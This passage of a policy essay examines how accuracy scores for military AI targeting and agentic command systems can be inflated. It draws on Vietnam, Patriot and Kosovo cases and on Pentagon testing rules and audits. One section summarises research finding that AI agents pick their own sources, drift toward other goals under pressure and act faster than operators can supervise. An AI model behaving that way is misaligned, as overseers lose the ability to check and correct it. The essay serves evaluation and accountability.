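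Scores become circular when the same sensor or software both picks the targets and provides the data used to check them. In Laos, analysts estimated how many supplies got through by subtracting crews' claimed kills, so false kills made the campaign look more effective. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical system that builds a picture of ships at sea and chooses which sensors to consult when it finds a gap. If the system fails to notice a gap, it never consults the sensor that would have revealed the missing ship. The tester then has trouble telling whether a change in the results came from the test conditions or from the system's choice of sources.

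Ukraine's video archive could create a milder form of this problem. Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training target-recognition software, holds about five million labeled battlefield images, Averre reports. Most come from DELTA, the military system that also stores the strike videos, and the Avengers software marks enemy objects in live drone video. Suppose 1,000 Russian vehicles pass through an area, the software marks 600, and crews spot another 100 that it missed. If developers test the software on the 700 vehicles in the archive, its recall will appear to be 86 percent, when it is actually 60 percent. Human labelers can remove false targets from the archive but can't add the 300 vehicles that no one saw.

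Even a fairly measured accuracy score can overstate how well a program will work in combat if conditions there differ from the training data. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle on the 40 civilian vehicle types. The network identified the vehicle correctly 57 percent of the time when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at a 30-degree difference and 26 percent at a 45-degree difference. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

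The gap between training and test angles did more harm when it affected only a few vehicle types. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those types fell from 22.4 to 9 percent, because the network mostly mistook them for types it had seen from the test angle. An army is likely to be in this position, with many images of common vehicles and few of the enemy's newest launcher. New settings are a separate problem, and a network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images still scored only 16.8 percent in them.

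These were small experiments on public data, and a fielded system with far more images should do better, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI program can pass the Pentagon's standard milestone of a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Similarly, Igloo White did well in its 1967 trial against trucks near Mu Gia Pass, but that trial didn't show how well it would do against men on foot.

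### What Vietnam's analysts did not have

The comparison with Vietnam is weakest on record-keeping. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) that Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in DELTA in June 2026 alone. Because the video still existed, Butusov could establish that an armored vehicle had survived. Captain Taylor could find double-counted trucks in the sensor records of 1971, but he had no pictures to show which signals had come from trucks.

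Developers can also rerun recognition software on stored images. If investigators learn that a launcher stood in a certain field last spring, they can run every version of the software on the pictures of that field and see which versions detect it. Seventh Air Force could not send a gunship crew back to the same truck to see whether they would judge the hit differently.

Stored data cover only the places where someone pointed a camera, and a log helps only if the people answering questions can search it. Central Command said it did not know whether AI had been used in the strikes that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which suggests that such searches are not yet routine.

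Replaying old data also works less well for AI agents, programs that choose their own sources and carry out several steps toward a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such programs to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues explain that an agent can give different answers to identical inputs, and that its behavior can change as it accumulates memories, even if nobody installs a new version. Investigators who run last month's data through the same agent may therefore get a different recommendation from the one the commander saw.

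## What would testing need in order to catch these errors?

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three checks normally applied to new American weapons that find their own targets. Lawyers ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully. Senior officials ask, before development and again before fielding, whether it meets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. Testers measure what it can do and where it fails. The lawyers and officials rely on much of the same evidence as the testers, so an inflated accuracy score could mislead all of them.

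### The rules as of December 2026

The senior officials apply the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

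The directive is a poor fit for Maven, which proposes targets that people then attack with other weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee's draft would write the review into law and require records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

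The Department of Defense's main documents for testers date from December 2024. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) governs operational testing, which establishes whether a system works in realistic conditions, and its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), applies it to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A February 2025 guidebook covers tests during development. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no replacement for the instruction through April 2026.

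The Pentagon can waive much of this testing. Its January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that may waive testing requirements not written into law, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. Trump's June memorandum made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and gave it no funding.

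### Who is left to do the testing

The law requires the Pentagon to have an independent office that judges whether weapons work, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The order also ended the office's work with the Institute for Defense Analyses, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The Jasons designed McNamara's barrier through the same institute in 1966.

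A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services have their own test teams, which can examine the other 95 or so. But a service that has chosen a weapon and is paying for it has a stake in the result, as Seventh Air Force had in its own strikes.

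A Senate bill, S.4784, would move testing even closer to the user by making the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk. The bill would also require rules on testing and human oversight before anyone fields AI in weapons. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is building its own Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027 and whose mission includes building unmanned weapons rapidly. An officer whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would be a poor choice to judge whether they work.

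Prewar testing cannot establish whom a strike killed. That is the job of the staff who track civilian harm. According to press accounts of the Minab review, the causes of the school strike included cuts to the staff who worked on preventing such harm. Africa Command has published no assessments of civilian harm since 2025.

### Do the rules suit targeting software?

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary program called "Targeting AI" through the planning steps the Pentagon requires of software buyers. The program combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. For comparison, they took an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps. At five points, including the labeling of training data and the design of tests, they judged whether the rules gave managers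 explicit, partial or no usable guidance.

The rules worked well for both programs on cybersecurity and on delivering software in stages. They gave little or no guidance on four matters specific to AI: the origin and quality of training data, which data produced which model, how to notice a model getting worse in use, and when to retrain it. For example, managers had rules about protecting data and securing the rights to it, but no standard for the quality of labels. A program office could follow every rule and still test its software on images in which the labelers had missed every camouflaged launcher.

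The ratings are two researchers' judgments about a hypothetical program. Their list of governing documents omits the December 2024 manual and the February 2025 guidebook on testing AI, so the guidance on testing may be better than they found. Their main complaint is that AI guidance is scattered across supplementary documents, where a busy manager can overlook it. The omissions do not weaken that complaint and may even illustrate it.

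Richard and colleagues examined the tests themselves. In 240 documented practices they found eight assumptions that AI agents weaken.

| What established tests assume | What an agent can do |
|---|---|
| Behavior has limits, so a sample can stand for the whole | Pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Choose its own sources |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | Take on new tools or subagents after approval |
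| Behavior is repeatable | Feed each step's output into the next, so that variations build up |
| Evidence stays current | Change as its memory grows, without any update |
| The objective stays the same | Drift toward another goal under operational pressure |
| Parts that work alone work together | Produce a plan that conflicts with another agent's valid plan |
| A person can supervise | Act and delegate too fast for the operator to step in |

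A program could therefore pass every required test without the results supporting any conclusion about combat. Richard and colleagues think testers could still support four narrower kinds of claim, if the methods for testing them mature. Testers could vouch for an agent within a bounded mission, such as tracking ships in one sea with named sensors. They could judge every step it took to reach an answer, since wrong steps can lead to a right answer. They could verify hard limits in the software, such as a block on proposing anything on a no-strike list. And they could measure how much its answers vary from run to run.

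Even repeated runs can miss errors. An agent that proposes a civilian building in 3 percent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs on one recorded night without doing so. Richard and colleagues propose making approval a continuing decision, with conditions under which it expires and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They did not assess whether operators can supervise such agents. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

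### What each safeguard would have caught

An independent scorer would have stopped the Army from crediting Patriots with destroying warheads merely because nobody had reported damage, a method that suited the program office and Raytheon. A scorer also needs the authority to change the published figure. In Laos, Colonel Tilton's reconnaissance wing, which did not fly the strikes, confirmed few of the claimed truck kills, but Seventh Air Force kept the crews' total. An independent scorer who applied the 40mm rule would still have missed the gunship error, because he would have counted the same trucks.

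To catch that error, the Air Force needed to set its criteria for a kill and test them on real trucks before the season began. If the firing test at Bien Hoa had taken place in October 1970 instead of May 1971, crews would have reported about a third fewer trucks destroyed, though much of the overcount would have remained. A similar trial would have shown that a Patriot computer recorded kills from six times the effective distance. Testers of recognition software would have to choose the cutoff score, the model version and the permitted distance between a mark and a real tank before they saw any results.

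Random checks on the ground could have reduced the remaining excess. Someone other than the crews would have picked claims at random and sent people to look. If 30 percent of claimed kills had been real, 50 visits would have put the share between roughly 17 and 43 percent, which is imprecise but enough to discredit the official total. South Vietnamese troops walked over part of the trail in February 1971 and could have carried a list of coordinates, although the North Vietnamese had towed away some wrecks, which would have made the crews' claims look less accurate than they were. In South Vietnam, a second team regrading randomly chosen hamlets could have revealed grade creep and pressure from superiors, if its members spoke the language and stayed after dark.

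Auditors of targeting software would also have to search places it had not flagged. Otherwise, as with the Lavender check, they would learn nothing about recall. An army can do part of this cheaply by parking its own vehicles at recorded spots and counting how many the software finds. This test would somewhat overstate recall if the software recognized those vehicles more reliably than the enemy's.

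Small random audits usually miss rare errors. If one target in 1,000 is a school, a random check of 100 targets will include no schools about nine times out of ten. Catching an error like the one at Minab calls for checking every target near a school or hospital, and every target whose record is more than, say, a year old. The first check would have selected the Minab building if the planners had a current map of schools, and the second if they had the date of the record.

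Reporting unclear cases as unclear would have changed the Kosovo figures the most. General Clark gave a figure of 93 tanks, including self-propelled guns. NATO could instead have reported physical evidence for 26 and weaker evidence for the other 67. The same practice would have replaced the F-117's 80 percent with GAO's range of 55 to 80 percent. Ranges are awkward to plan with, but they are better than a single figure that is too high.

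None of these safeguards shows whether a system helped. Showing that would have required a comparison group, both for the sensor advisories to gunships in 1971 and for Maven in Somalia. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a harm rate of one strike in seven from one in five, an experiment would need nearly 700 strikes with the software and as many without it. Airwars had 153 and 64. An easier method is to let analysts mark targets first, then show them the software's suggestions and record what they change, as Kahn and colleagues did with their cadets. Every analyst can still use the software, and the record shows which targets it added. This method cannot reveal errors that the analysts and the software share.

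Finally, testers have to apply corrections to earlier totals. If Seventh Air Force had revised its official total after the recount, readers could have seen that much of the apparent improvement since the previous year came from a change in the counting rule. An army that adopts a stricter test for its software should rerun the earlier versions on stored images under the same test, or it may mistake the effect of the change for a decline in performance.

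### Secrecy, cost and closed ground

A published error rate can help the enemy. An opponent who learned that recognition software failed in snow would move his tanks when it snowed. This is a good reason to keep detailed scores from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from cleared auditors or Congress. Secrecy had made the truck count hard for Congress to question.

Browne and Bailey concede that testing AI properly may take thousands of simulated missions, which costs money and delays fielding. They think the tests are worthwhile because failure in combat could be far worse, and because simulators keep making such tests cheaper. The sums involved are small compared with spending on the programs. Lugo and Davis report that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon expected to save a little over $300 million a year by shrinking the office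 that oversees operational testing of all its weapons, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

Lack of access to the ground is harder to solve. No American could have inspected a random sample of wrecks near Mu Gia Pass in 1970, and nobody can inspect most targets in Iran. New satellite images, examined by analysts who have not seen the software's label, could still show whether a building matches its description. Amnesty's researchers found the wall at Minab that way. Images would rarely show who was inside, so the result of a strike on people would often have to be recorded as "unknown," which is better than using the attacker's own estimate.

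### Speed, and the case for looser rules

The older test procedures suit a missile that stays the same for twenty years, but they have real faults when a model keeps changing. Although Kane and Chaudhry worry about the Pentagon's haste, they think it was long overdue in clearing away old barriers, and they call testing once and deploying forever obsolete for such models. Wood and Hamilton add that fielded models benefit from retraining on fresh battlefield data, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. A defect found only at the end also forces developers to redo every version built on top of it.

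Wood and Hamilton propose putting legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development. This could catch a bad design early. But companies would decide when to consult the advisers, who are explicitly not intended as an extra layer of oversight, so someone else would still have to score the result. Wood and Hamilton also warn against simply cutting rules, many of which exist because of past accidents, some fatal.

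Kane and Chaudhry object to the 30-day deadline because operators will learn to distrust a model, and stop using it, if nobody has worked out how it fails. Thirty days may be enough for a computer to rerun a recognition model on a large store of labeled images, but it is very little time to learn how tired officers respond to the model's mistakes. Continuous testing also takes more work than a single test, so the need to reform the procedures is not a reason to cut testing staff.

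The argument that delay leads to deaths is strongest for defensive weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said in October 2026 that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat." Suppose 20 drones a day attack a base, and its gunners stop 14 unaided and 17 with new software. Each month of delay lets 90 more drones through. This assumes that the software stops three more a day, which a test would check. If it stops none and occasionally fires on friendly aircraft, the delay saves lives. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the danger to American and allied troops in a letter to Hegseth about the rewriting of the autonomy directive (Gallego 2026).

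Commanders can also measure a weapon's performance while rushing it into the field. The Army had good reason to rush Patriots to Saudi Arabia with little testing against Scuds, but much less reason to run them without recorders, because a trial on one battery could have shown whether the recorders caused malfunctions. Checking a fixed building on a target list is usually easier still, often requiring no more than a current photograph.
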